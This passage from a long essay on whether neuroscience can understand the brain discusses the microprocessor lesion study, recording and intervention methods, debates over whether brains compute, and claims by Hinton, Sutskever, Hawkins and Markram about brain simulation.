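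Neuroscientists often work out what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording jammed the chip's transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, almost 45%, made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, are not dedicated to that game. They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a fourth game would probably have picked out a different set.

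The second method was the tuning curve, a plot of a neuron's firing rate against some feature of the world, such as the angle of an edge. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as neurons can be, but none of the five they illustrated deals directly with brightness. The tuning probably arises because the game passes through stages that differ both in what is on the screen and in what the chip is calculating. Suppose a transistor switches 80 times per thousand steps while the program works out a score, which it displays in white, and 20 times while it draws a black background. The transistor will seem tuned to bright pixels, but it would switch just as often if the score were black.

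They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a calculation that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Groups of neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, which researchers often treat as a clue to how the neurons interact. Transistors produce it too, though they interact in a very simple way, so it is weak evidence about how neurons interact.

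Averaging activity over small areas of the chip gave signals like those from an electrode in brain tissue. Their strength fell smoothly as frequency rose, as it does in brain recordings, and different areas had different rhythms. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and do not help trace the flow of information. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it also linked two halves of the decoder that work independently, and in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

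Dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few combined signals, did best. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, choosing that number because it gave the most interpretable result. Some of these signals followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are important to the chip, but someone who knew only that they existed would not know what the chip does with the data it reads.

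Even with the complete wiring diagram, an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections did not uncover the chip's overall organisation, though it found some groups with real roles, such as storing a digit.

### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publication, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip responds the same way every time, unlike a brain. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and learning changes their connections. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications. Sejnowski therefore sees no reason why methods for studying one should work on the other.

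Several of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and its wiring never changes. Brains also have spare circuits, which make lesions harder to interpret because an important part may seem unnecessary when another takes over its work. But brain areas may be more specialised than the parts of a processor, where the same adder serves every program. If so, a neuron's tuning may be a better guide to its job than a transistor's. Jonas and Kording accept this possibility but suspect that the specialisation is partly an illusion.

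The choice of behaviours is a more serious problem. Starting a video game uses much of the chip at once, so breaking a part shows only that the game needed it. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one computation, but they rarely succeed completely.

The same methods have also succeeded on real neural circuits. Recording, silencing and stimulating neurons led to the detailed account of the fly's compass described earlier, but there the researchers knew from a theory what to look for. Jonas and Kording had ruled out such guidance. They point out that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

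Their own conclusions are fairly moderate. They do not think the brain is impossible to understand, and they call the chip's wiring diagram the crucial first step towards simulating it. But they doubt that collecting more data and analysing it in the usual ways will be enough. They want theories that predict what to look for, analyses that can detect a hierarchy of parts, and a habit of testing methods on complicated systems that people already understand.

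Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, which avoids some of the objections to the chip. These networks are more like brains than a processor is, because they learn their tasks and their units add up weighted inputs. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, but researchers can check a method's answer by changing the network and seeing whether it behaves as predicted. Tuning curves have done badly in such tests. In several studies, strongly tuned units mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

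### What researchers can record now

Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of their chip. Nobody has recordings nearly that complete for a brain, and each recording method has different limitations.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Single spikes, to the millisecond | Cells close to the probes |
| Calcium imaging | Up to about a million in mouse cortex | Usually 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to show every spike | About 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of the worm's neurons, 1 to 2% of a mouse's |
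| Voltage imaging | Up to about 19,000 in young zebrafish | 200 images a second, fast enough to detect single spikes | Up to a quarter of a young zebrafish's neurons |
| fMRI | None individually | Seconds | The whole human brain |

The main advance in electrodes is the Neuropixels probe, a hair-thin strip of silicon with hundreds of recording sites. Earlier probes could pick up only a few dozen neurons. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, used Neuropixels probes to map activity across the mouse brain and published the map in *Nature* in September 2025. EARA's *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species* puts the total at more than 620,000 neurons recorded in 139 mice.

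Mice had to turn a small wheel to bring a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Signals about the pattern appeared first in the brain's visual areas, but activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. The 620,000 neurons come from hundreds of separate recordings, so the map of their activity cannot show how they all act together. The software that sorts spikes by neuron classified only about 76,000 of them as cleanly separated from their neighbours.

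When Zanichelli and colleagues published their review in September 2025, no method met their standard of recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while detecting single spikes. Calcium imaging came closest to covering that share of neurons. Recordings were at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life, and sensors existed for only a small fraction of the chemical signals in the brain. The fly has the best wiring diagrams, but its brain is awkward to image because air-filled tubes run through it.

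The biggest advance since then is in voltage imaging, which uses proteins whose brightness changes directly with a neuron's voltage. These changes are small, about 10% in zebrafish, compared with more than 50% for many calcium signals. A microscope can also collect only a limited amount of light in a given time. As *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* explains, researchers have to divide that light among sharper images, faster images and cleaner signals.

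*Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that scans 30 layers of a young zebrafish's brain about 200 times a second. The scan covered about 85% of the brain's volume, and the rest was in the shadow of the eye or too blurred. In four fish, the microscope recorded usable signals from between 12,935 and 19,039 of the roughly 78,000 neurons in each brain. A flash of ultraviolet light set off a sequence of activity that crossed the fish's main visual area in about a fifth of a second, a pattern that calcium imaging would have blurred.

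According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain*, the researchers had hoped to get the voltage protein into every neuron, but only about a quarter gave acceptable signals, which is still far from 90%. Each neuron is also measured only once every 5 milliseconds, so two spikes 2 milliseconds apart will often fall within the same scan, and some neurons are sensitive to gaps that short.

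### From correlation to cause

Even a perfect recording shows only which neurons' activity is correlated. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, and B and C are not connected. When A fires 10 times a second, B and C each fire 5 times, and when A fires 20 times, they each fire 10. A recording of only B and C would show their firing rates rising and falling together, as they would if B were driving C. If A's spikes reached B slightly before C, a Granger causality test would also wrongly indicate that B drives C.

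An experiment can tell these possibilities apart. If a researcher makes B fire 5 extra spikes and C does not change, B is not driving C. Silencing a neuron tests whether its activity is necessary for an effect, and stimulating it tests whether its activity is sufficient. In the International Brain Laboratory's map, movement-related activity appeared almost everywhere in the brain, but that does not mean that almost every area helps to decide on or produce the movement.

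Interventions can mislead too. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues studied monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in LIP, an area of the parietal cortex, become more active as a monkey nears its decision, so many researchers thought LIP helped to make the decision. Katz and colleagues silenced it with a drug, and the monkeys decided about as well as before. But in 2022 Danique Jeurissen, Michael Shadlen and colleagues found that silencing LIP did bias monkeys' decisions at first, and that the bias faded while the area was still silent. Other parts of the brain had apparently compensated, so a researcher who tested the monkeys too late could have concluded that LIP did nothing.

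Systematic interventions can give a fuller picture. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues (2024), who filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. In each experiment they silenced one of 23 types of neuron that carry visual signals into the male's central brain. They trained an artificial network to predict the male's movements and song, switching off the matching unit whenever the data came from a fly with a silenced type. The network was trained without neural recordings, but its units' activity had a correlation of 0.35 with the responses of real neurons. It also predicted that these types work in combination rather than each controlling its own behaviour. Listing only what goes wrong when each type is silenced could have led to the same mistake as the "Donkey Kong transistors".

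New equipment lets researchers stimulate neurons in one brain area and record the effects in others. The Transmitter's *Holographic mesoscope reads, writes from different cortical regions simultaneously* (2026) describes a microscope that uses light to do both. In one demonstration, researchers used it to activate about 150 neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) while recording from six visual areas. They can therefore follow a known signal from one area to the next instead of inferring its route from correlations.

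But nobody can test every combination of neurons. To make the worm signal atlas, researchers stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds. At that pace, stimulating every pair of the worm's 302 neurons once would take 16 days, and every group of three more than four years. Stimulating every pair in a fly's brain would take over nine thousand years. Researchers therefore need some idea of how a circuit works to choose which experiments to do.

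### How much of the visual cortex is explained

V1 is probably the most studied part of the cortex. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of its function neuroscientists could explain. They reasoned that electrodes tend to find large, active neurons and miss quiet ones, so researchers had sampled only about 40% of the types of response in V1. For the neurons they had sampled, the best models explained perhaps 30 to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, leaving roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained.

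Both numbers have since improved. Calcium imaging records thousands of neurons at once, including many that rarely fire. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues found that artificial networks could account for about half of the explainable variation in macaque V1 neurons' responses to natural images. By the same measure, the video-trained mouse model described in the previous section accounts for about 42%.

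There is no agreed update to Olshausen and Field's figure, and the evidence doesn't justify saying that half of V1 is now explained. Cadena and colleagues studied only 166 neurons and left out those whose responses were unreliable. Such neurons may be common. In a 2020 survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual areas of mice, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute found that the largest group did not respond reliably to any of the images or films shown. The estimate of half also assumes that predicting neurons' responses amounts to explaining them, which is often untrue, as the previous section explained.

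### Too little data or too little theory?

Zanichelli and colleagues think a shortage of data severely limits whole-brain models, so they want the combined measurements and interventions described earlier.

Others think the field mainly lacks theory. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined neuroscientists who find a computer and study it with their usual equipment. One group maps the heat it gives off during different tasks. By comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 broken ones, the group learns to diagnose a faulty disk controller. The diagnosis is useful, as brain scans are in medicine, but the group cannot explain how a computer works. Brown thinks neuroscience has a patchwork of models, whereas engineers have circuit theory. He wants every neuroscientist to learn enough mathematics to follow the models.

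*How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* adds that the field borrows many of its concepts from other subjects. It argues that psychological concepts, for example, are suited to describing behaviour but were never meant to explain how neurons produce it. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, points out that engineers understand computers because they can translate between levels of description, following a feature of a program down to instructions and instructions down to transistors. Coward thinks a similar hierarchy is possible for brains, based on detecting conditions and recommending behaviours, but this is a proposal, not an established theory.

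Supporters of theory still see some use for large datasets. Jonas warned against collecting them without theories that experiments could refute, but told Science News that they are not useless. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who broadly agreed with the criticism of current methods, said that "the right dataset will be useful".

What is missing varies between circuits. Simulations of the fly's brain lack particular measurements, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input, and no theory can supply those. By contrast, neuroscientists have recorded from V1 for more than sixty years and still do not agree on what it computes. More recordings of the same kind are unlikely to settle that. The chip experiment and the difficulty of interpreting artificial networks support this view, because complete access to every part was not enough in either case.

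A theory can also go untested for years when the right data are missing. Researchers proposed the compass's ring circuit in 1995 but saw its bump of activity in the fly only twenty years later, once they had proteins that light up when neurons are active.

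## Whether the brain computes, and in what sense

Neuroscientists disagree about what V1 computes, and some scientists and philosophers doubt that it computes anything. The definition of computation used so far, turning inputs into outputs by a process that carries information, is too loose to settle whether V1 computes. A sundial fits that definition because it turns the sun's position into the position of a shadow, but few people would say that a sundial computes.

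### When a rock counts as a computer

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if we can match its states to those of a program, so that when the program moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the matching states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a rock warming in the morning sun to illustrate how little this requires. Suppose the rock's temperature goes from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13, and a program only switches between 0 and 1. If we match 10 and 12 degrees to 0, and 11 and 13 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so by Putnam's definition it is running the program.

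In 1988 Putnam turned this into an objection, arguing that any ordinary object passes through enough states to match every program that has finitely many states and takes no input. John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movement of the molecules in the wall behind him matches the word processor WordStar. If so, "the brain computes" may be true, but it doesn't distinguish brains from other objects.

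The usual reply is that matching one sequence of events is not enough, because a computer must also give the right output when its input changes. An adding machine that gives 5 for 2 and 3 would have given 6 for 2 and 4. A rock fails this test because at 10 degrees it warms to 11 in the morning but cools to 9 in the evening, and Searle's wall fails because it does not respond to typing. David Chalmers and others also require each state to cause the next. The rock fails this test too, because the sun warms it, rather than its previous temperature. Neuroscientists run similar tests when they intervene in a circuit, as when Kim and colleagues created a second bump of activity in the fly's compass to see how the ring would respond.

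These conditions stop the wall from running WordStar, but the wall still computes something, since every object has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts this. On his view, a particular computation would explain thinking, and the rock performs a different, much less interesting one. Schweizer goes further in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019), arguing that the objection fails even if we keep Putnam's original definition.

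Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) proposed a stricter test. A physical state must give exactly as much information about what comes next in the computation as the program state it matches. A rock fails because its temperature gives too much information. If the rock is at 12 degrees, you know it is at its second 0, with one step left in the sequence, which you can't tell from the symbol 0 alone.

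### Systems whose job is to compute

Piccinini's own theory, the mechanistic account, defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process signals according to a rule that depends on differences between the signals, not on what they are made of. An adding machine qualifies because the same rule works with toothed wheels or transistors. A stomach has a function and organised parts, but it does not compute because digestion requires real acid and real food. A hurricane does not compute because it has no function, even though a computer can simulate one.

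The account also allows for mistakes. If an adding machine with a broken gear tooth gives 6 for 2 + 3, we can say that it has miscalculated, whereas on a purely causal account it is correctly computing some other function.

There is a fair case that brains compute on the mechanistic account. Evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood without anyone designing it, and nervous systems can have functions in the same way. The eye, ear and skin turn light, sound and pressure into the same kind of spikes, and the electrodes of a cochlear implant can replace lost cells in the inner ear. This suggests that the pattern of the signals matters more than the material. That is less clear for neuromodulators, whose effects depend on which receptors each cell has. The account also requires researchers to know what a circuit is for, which is part of the dispute about V1.

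Even a system that clearly computes can fit several descriptions of what it computes. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "and" if a spike stands for 1 and silence for 0. If silence stands for 1 and a spike for 0, the same neuron computes "or", because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Engineers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each voltage means. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call brains, ant colonies and cells "non-constructed computers", because nobody made that decision for them and scientists have to infer or impose it. They show that many such systems are consistent with infinitely many computations.

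Both descriptions of the neuron predict the same spikes, so we don't need to choose between them to know when it will fire. The choice matters more to someone looking for the one program that the brain runs. Some philosophers choose by asking what the signals represent, an approach Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". But philosophers disagree about what makes a spike represent anything.

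### The steam engine's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder described a device that solves a control problem without seeming to compute. Eighteenth-century steam engines had to turn at a steady speed even as their load and steam pressure changed. A programmer might solve this with a routine that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to move the steam valve and moves it.

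James Watt's governor works differently. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and the rising arms close the valve, which slows the engine. The angle θ of the arms from the vertical follows

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms out, the second pulls them down and the third damps the movement. Arms 0.4 metres long settle at about 52 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 63 degrees at 70. The angle and the engine's speed change each other at the same time, so the process has no separate steps of measuring and calculating.

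Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than like the routine. If so, we should explain a brain with equations for how its state changes together with the body and surroundings. His best argument is that we can explain the governor completely with such equations, and that talk of symbols and instructions would add nothing.

William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does stand for the engine's speed, since it varies with the speed and is used to control the valve for that reason. Describing a system with differential equations also doesn't rule out computation, because analogue computers work by letting continuous quantities change according to such equations. The fly's compass obeys an equation of this kind and also adds up the fly's turns. *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience* (2021) treats rhythms and sequences of neural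 activity as a layer of computation.

The governor is also an easy case, because it only has to react to the current speed. A fly keeping its heading in the dark, or a person planning next week's journey, has to use information that the senses are not currently supplying. Van Gelder showed that intelligent-looking control does not always need computation, but this is far from showing that thought does not need it.

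### Brette's case against codes and programs

Romain Brette, who criticised the debate over firing rates and spike timing, also asked in 2019 whether "coding" is a suitable metaphor for the brain. Neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes the angle of an edge when its firing rate varies with the angle. But that relation holds for an experimenter who knows which stimuli are possible and keeps everything else constant.

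Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second for a bright edge at its preferred angle, and half as often if the edge is either 20 degrees off or at half the contrast. Twenty spikes a second could then come from a bright edge at the wrong angle or a faint one at the right angle. The animal has only the spikes and cannot check which edge is there. As in the debate over spike timing, Brette asks what the activity causes. The chip transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of a pixel illustrate his point.

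A defender of coding can answer that two neurons together can distinguish edges that one neuron cannot. If the second neuron's preferred angle is 40 degrees away from the first's, the bright edge halfway between them makes both fire 20 times a second, while the faint edge makes the first fire 20 times and the second only about once. The two firing rates carry the information, but a researcher still has to find out whether later neurons use it, as Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge for spike timing.

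According to Wang Xie's *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?", 2026), DeepMind researchers had a more practical answer to Brette's 2019 paper. Their Go-playing program AlphaGo succeeded without anyone considering neural codes, so the metaphor made no difference to them. That may be a good reason for engineers to ignore the argument, but it doesn't help neuroscientists who use the metaphor in their explanations.

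Brette's 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, extends the criticism to computation itself. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of on-off units can carry out any logical operation, but only if someone gives the connections suitable strengths. Wang explains Brette's objection by comparing two properties of a lamp: the brightness knob, which its owner sets, and the bulb's temperature, which changes by itself once the lamp is on. Modellers treat synaptic strengths like the knob, but in a brain they change all the time without anyone setting them, like the temperature. The genome does not list them, and evolution does not follow a plan that could specify them. An animal can't choose them either, so although a cat can learn to open a fridge, it can't reprogram itself to play chess.

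This is a strong argument against calling the brain a programmable, general-purpose computer. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that the brain computes, because many computing devices, such as mechanical adding machines, do one fixed job and have no program that a user can change. The weights of an artificial network also change by a rule during training, without anyone choosing each one, and the network still computes.

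Brette would probably answer that an engineer chose the rule and the goal. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, says that a machine is something someone makes for a purpose, using knowledge and planning, and that organisms are not made that way. The transcript of Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* begins, "Neurons are not components, they are living units." Brette also experiments on single-celled organisms similar to *Paramecium*, which avoid harm and change their behaviour with experience although they have no neurons. This shows that flexible behaviour doesn't require a neural network, but not that neurons fail to compute. Wolpert and Korbel count gene networks inside single cells as possible computers too.

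### Catching a ball

Ecological psychology, which James Gibson founded in the mid-twentieth century, starts from the animal in its surroundings. Embodied approaches similarly hold that the body does some of what is usually credited to the brain. Their best argument is that psychologists often make a task look harder than it is by describing it badly.

Consider a fielder running to catch a high ball. It seems that the brain must estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate where it will land and send the legs there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an easier way. Imagine the ball's image rising on a vertical pane of glass in front of the fielder's eyes. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, and air resistance is negligible, the image rises at a constant speed:

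tan α = gt / 2v

α is the angle at which the fielder looks up, t the time since the hit and v the ball's horizontal speed. At 20 metres per second, tan α grows by about 0.25 every second. If the image speeds up, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if it slows down, the ball will fall short. The fielder can therefore run backwards or forwards until the image rises steadily, without ever working out the landing point.

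A computationalist can accept all of this. Something still has to detect whether the image is speeding up and adjust running speed accordingly, and a programmer could write that rule in a few lines. The example shows that the brain may compute something much simpler than researchers assumed, so there may be no estimate of the landing point to find in the cortex.

The same example weakens an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith against the computational view, which Simon (2024) sets out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* to defend that view. Landgrebe and Smith hold that some complex systems are too chaotic for anyone to model accurately, yet people cope with such systems every day. They conclude that our brains are not computers, because a computer could cope only by modelling at least some of these systems accurately. This claim about modelling looks like the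 weakest step. A robot that ran Chapman's rule could catch a ball in gusty wind by correcting its course as it went, with no model of the air, and it would still be a computer.

Other researchers want a new central metaphor. The philosopher Andrea Hiott proposes thinking of the mind as navigating rather than computing, according to The Transmitter's *Should neuroscience shift from a computational mind to a navigating one?* (2026). Hiott starts from the hippocampus, which researchers have studied both for its role in memory and as a map for navigation. But computational models have done best on navigation, so the two metaphors may not conflict much.

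### The panel of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Paul Middlebrooks, host of the podcast Brain Inspired, published a debate on whether neuroscientists should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all. The guests were the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa of the University of Maryland and Xaq Pitkow of Carnegie Mellon University, and the philosopher Luis Favela of Indiana University (The Transmitter, *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, 2026).

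Pitkow is the closest of the three to the computational tradition. In his interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, he hoped to find principles behind the mess that evolution left, because "the only things that are understandable are the principles". He looks for the best algorithm a brain could use given its limits. He doesn't think the brain trains itself by gradient descent, the stepwise reduction of error used in artificial networks, though it may do something close to it. A risk of this approach is that almost any behaviour can look optimal if the researcher can choose the limits after seeing it.

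Pessoa mainly objects to dividing the brain into parts with one job each. His book *The Entangled Brain* (2022) argues that perception, thought and emotion are intertwined across many regions. In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024), he also looks for something better than network models. These arguments count more against the weighted-network claim than against the claim that the brain computes, since a system can compute without neatly separated parts.

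Favela, who comes from ecological psychology, and the philosopher Edouard Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers about what they mean by "representation", a word the two discussed again on a panel for The Transmitter (2025). The respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representing something, and preferred to describe the brain's responses in plain causal terms. Favela and Machery raised the possibility of reforming the concept or dropping it. That is awkward for anyone who, like Fodor, defines computation through representation, but less of a problem for the mechanistic account, which doesn't use the concept. Scientists can also be unsure how to apply a word that refers to something real, as biologists are with "species".

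### What depends on the answer

For many experiments, it matters very little whether researchers think the brain computes. A researcher who thinks the fly's compass computes a heading and one who thinks it is only a dynamical system would write down the same equations and stimulate the same neurons. The distinction matters more in areas such as V1, where it affects what researchers look for. Someone who expects a computation will ask what the outputs are for and which steps produce them, while an ecological psychologist may first study how the animal moves its eyes.

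A middle position is that computation is a useful simplification. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta built computational models of cells in the visual system and later wrote a book about simplification in neuroscience. Cooperrider (2026), in *Why the brain is not a computer*, introduces an interview with her by describing the analogy between brains and computers as enormously productive but possibly misleading. A model can predict a neuron's responses whether or not the neuron computes, just as a weather model can predict rain whether or not the atmosphere computes.

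This question matters more for brain emulation. A simulated adding machine really adds, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. If remembering and planning are computations in Piccinini's sense, a sufficiently accurate emulation would really remember and plan, whatever material it ran on. If they depend on being a living body, the emulation would only imitate them, however well it predicted behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that such an emulation could be accurate enough, because they consider the brain one of the systems that no computer can model adequately.

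Saying that brains compute leaves open what kind of computing they do. A digital computer works on strings of separate symbols and responds to each symbol's position. An analogue computer works on quantities that vary continuously. Spikes are all-or-nothing, like symbols, but their rates and timing vary continuously, and they do not form strings in any obvious way. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar therefore argued in 2013 that neural computation is a distinct kind, neither digital nor analogue.

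Milinkovic and Aru take a related view, which they call biological computationalism. They think ion flows and electric fields are part of the brain's computation. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2025) presents this view as a third path, on which brains compute, but not as software running on neural hardware. Both views are compatible with everything earlier sections said about dendrites, axon delays and neuromodulators. Those findings are evidence against treating the brain as a layered network of weighted sums, but such networks are only one of many kinds of system that compute.

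## Claims that the brain is understood, and what is inferred from them

Philosophers still argue about what kind of computing brains do, but some people who build artificial neural networks think the general answer is obvious. In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on such networks, said that humans are neural nets and that there seemed to be "no other way the brain could work", according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*.

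Three years later Hinton told GV (2022), Google's venture-capital arm, that when you don't understand something like the brain, it helps to make simple models that you know are wrong in many respects. His example was Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Electrons don't actually move this way, but the model correctly predicted the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Hinton seems to accept something close to the sufficiency reading of the weighted-network claim, that units and weights determine what a brain computes, but he rejects the understanding reading, that we therefore know how it works.

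OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a different claim in a speech in June 2025. He said "the brain is a biological computer," so a digital computer should be able to do the same things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. This argument assumes that the brain's abilities come from computation and that a digital machine can do that computation. It doesn't depend on the weighted-network claim, because the computation could involve dendrites and neuropeptides as well as weights.

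A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, criticises Sutskever for assuming in a 2024 talk that an artificial neuron is computationally equivalent to a biological one. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a whole network of artificial units to copy one simulated pyramidal cell, so the assumption is wrong for such cells. It may still be good enough for some purposes, as Lynn's simple models of recorded activity suggest.

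Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* that the neocortex applies one "very repetitive" algorithm to many different problems. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the human brain, and he says it makes up about 75% of the whole. It looks similar from one area to the next, which makes the idea reasonable, but we can't tell from that similarity what the algorithm is.

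### Almost anything can be modelled as a weighted network

Hinton's "no other way" is hard to refute, partly because weighted networks are so flexible. Suppose a list of numbers x describes the state of some system, and the system changes smoothly according to

dx/dt = F(x)

The governor of a steam engine running at a steady speed is a system of this kind, where x is the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of their swing. In 1989 George Cybenko and other mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as you like, if it has enough units. In 1993 Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura used this kind of result to show that a recurrent network can approximate the behavior of any smooth system for a limited time.

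The proof uses the fact that a unit that turns negative totals into zero can add one bend to a graph, so a layer of such units can approximate a curve with short straight pieces. With ten equal pieces, the largest error in approximating x² between 0 and 1 is 0.0025, and with a hundred it is 0.000025. The network uses such an approximation to calculate how the system's state is changing at each moment, and its loops add up the changes.

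The time limit comes from errors that grow. Suppose the network gets the rate of change wrong by at most ε, and two nearby states of the system move apart at a rate of at most L times the distance between them. After a time T, the network's state is off by at most

(ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

If ε is 0.001 per day and L is 0.5 per day, the error is at most 0.29 after ten days but could reach 44 after twenty. To guarantee the same accuracy on day 20 as on day 10, the network would have to approximate F about 150 times more accurately, which usually takes more units.

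Weather forecasting shows that a model can predict a system well without working the way the system does. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a trained network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own prediction as the input for the next six hours. Over ten days it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of the measures its developers tested. Nobody concludes from this that the atmosphere is a network of adjustable weights, because GraphCast's weights don't correspond to anything in the air.

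The same reasoning applies to a brain. Dendritic voltages, spikes travelling down an axon and neuropeptide concentrations could all be included in x, and a large enough recurrent network could probably track the brain's state for a while, apart from random noise. So "the brain can be modelled as a weighted network" is probably true, but it implies little more than that brains change smoothly. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies how many units the network has, what they stand for and what the model leaves out.

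Beniaguev and colleagues' network used seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 units, to model one neuron. If every human neuron needed that many, the whole brain would need about 77 trillion. That is an overestimate, since most neurons are smaller and simpler than the one modeled. But in any network of this sort, a unit doesn't correspond to a neuron, or a weight to a synapse, so measuring every synapse would not give us the network's weights.

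The sufficiency reading avoids this problem by using one unit for each neuron and one weight for each connection, which also makes it possible to refute. Shiu and colleagues built their simulated fly brain in roughly this way, and tests on living flies confirmed some of its predictions and contradicted others. Whittington and Dorrell's thesis is also testable, because they list the details they add to a bare network and the details they expect not to matter. The approximation theorems can't support either claim, because they show only that suitable weights exist for some network, which may be enormous, and not how to find them.

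### A forecast with a deadline

Henry Markram thought the way to understand the brain was to rebuild it in detail. In 2005 he began the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which aimed first to simulate a column of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's neocortex. According to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he told an audience in May 2006 that a model of the whole brain might not be finished "in our lifetime".

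By 2009 Markram had become much more confident. In his TED talk *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he said that simulating the neocortex takes "only a handful of equations", such as Hodgkin and Huxley's, and a very big computer. Each neuron needed the power of one laptop, so the rat's column took 10,000 laptops' worth, which IBM could fit into a refrigerator-sized machine. At that rate a human brain would take 8.6 million such machines. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and promised that if it worked, a hologram would give a talk at TED.

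Markram's simulated cells had branching dendrites and many kinds of ion channel, so he was not claiming that brains are networks of point neurons. His forecast assumed that once you have the equations for the parts, simulating the whole brain is mostly a matter of computing power. But each equation also needs numbers, such as how many channels of each type sit on each branch and how strong each synapse is, and in 2009 nobody could measure these across a human brain.

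In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large research programmes. In its first year he said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The grant proposal was more cautious, promising computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately" a copy of the brain's computational abilities.

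Within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission. Mediators recommended concrete goals that the project could reach in the time available, and in February 2015 its board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one.

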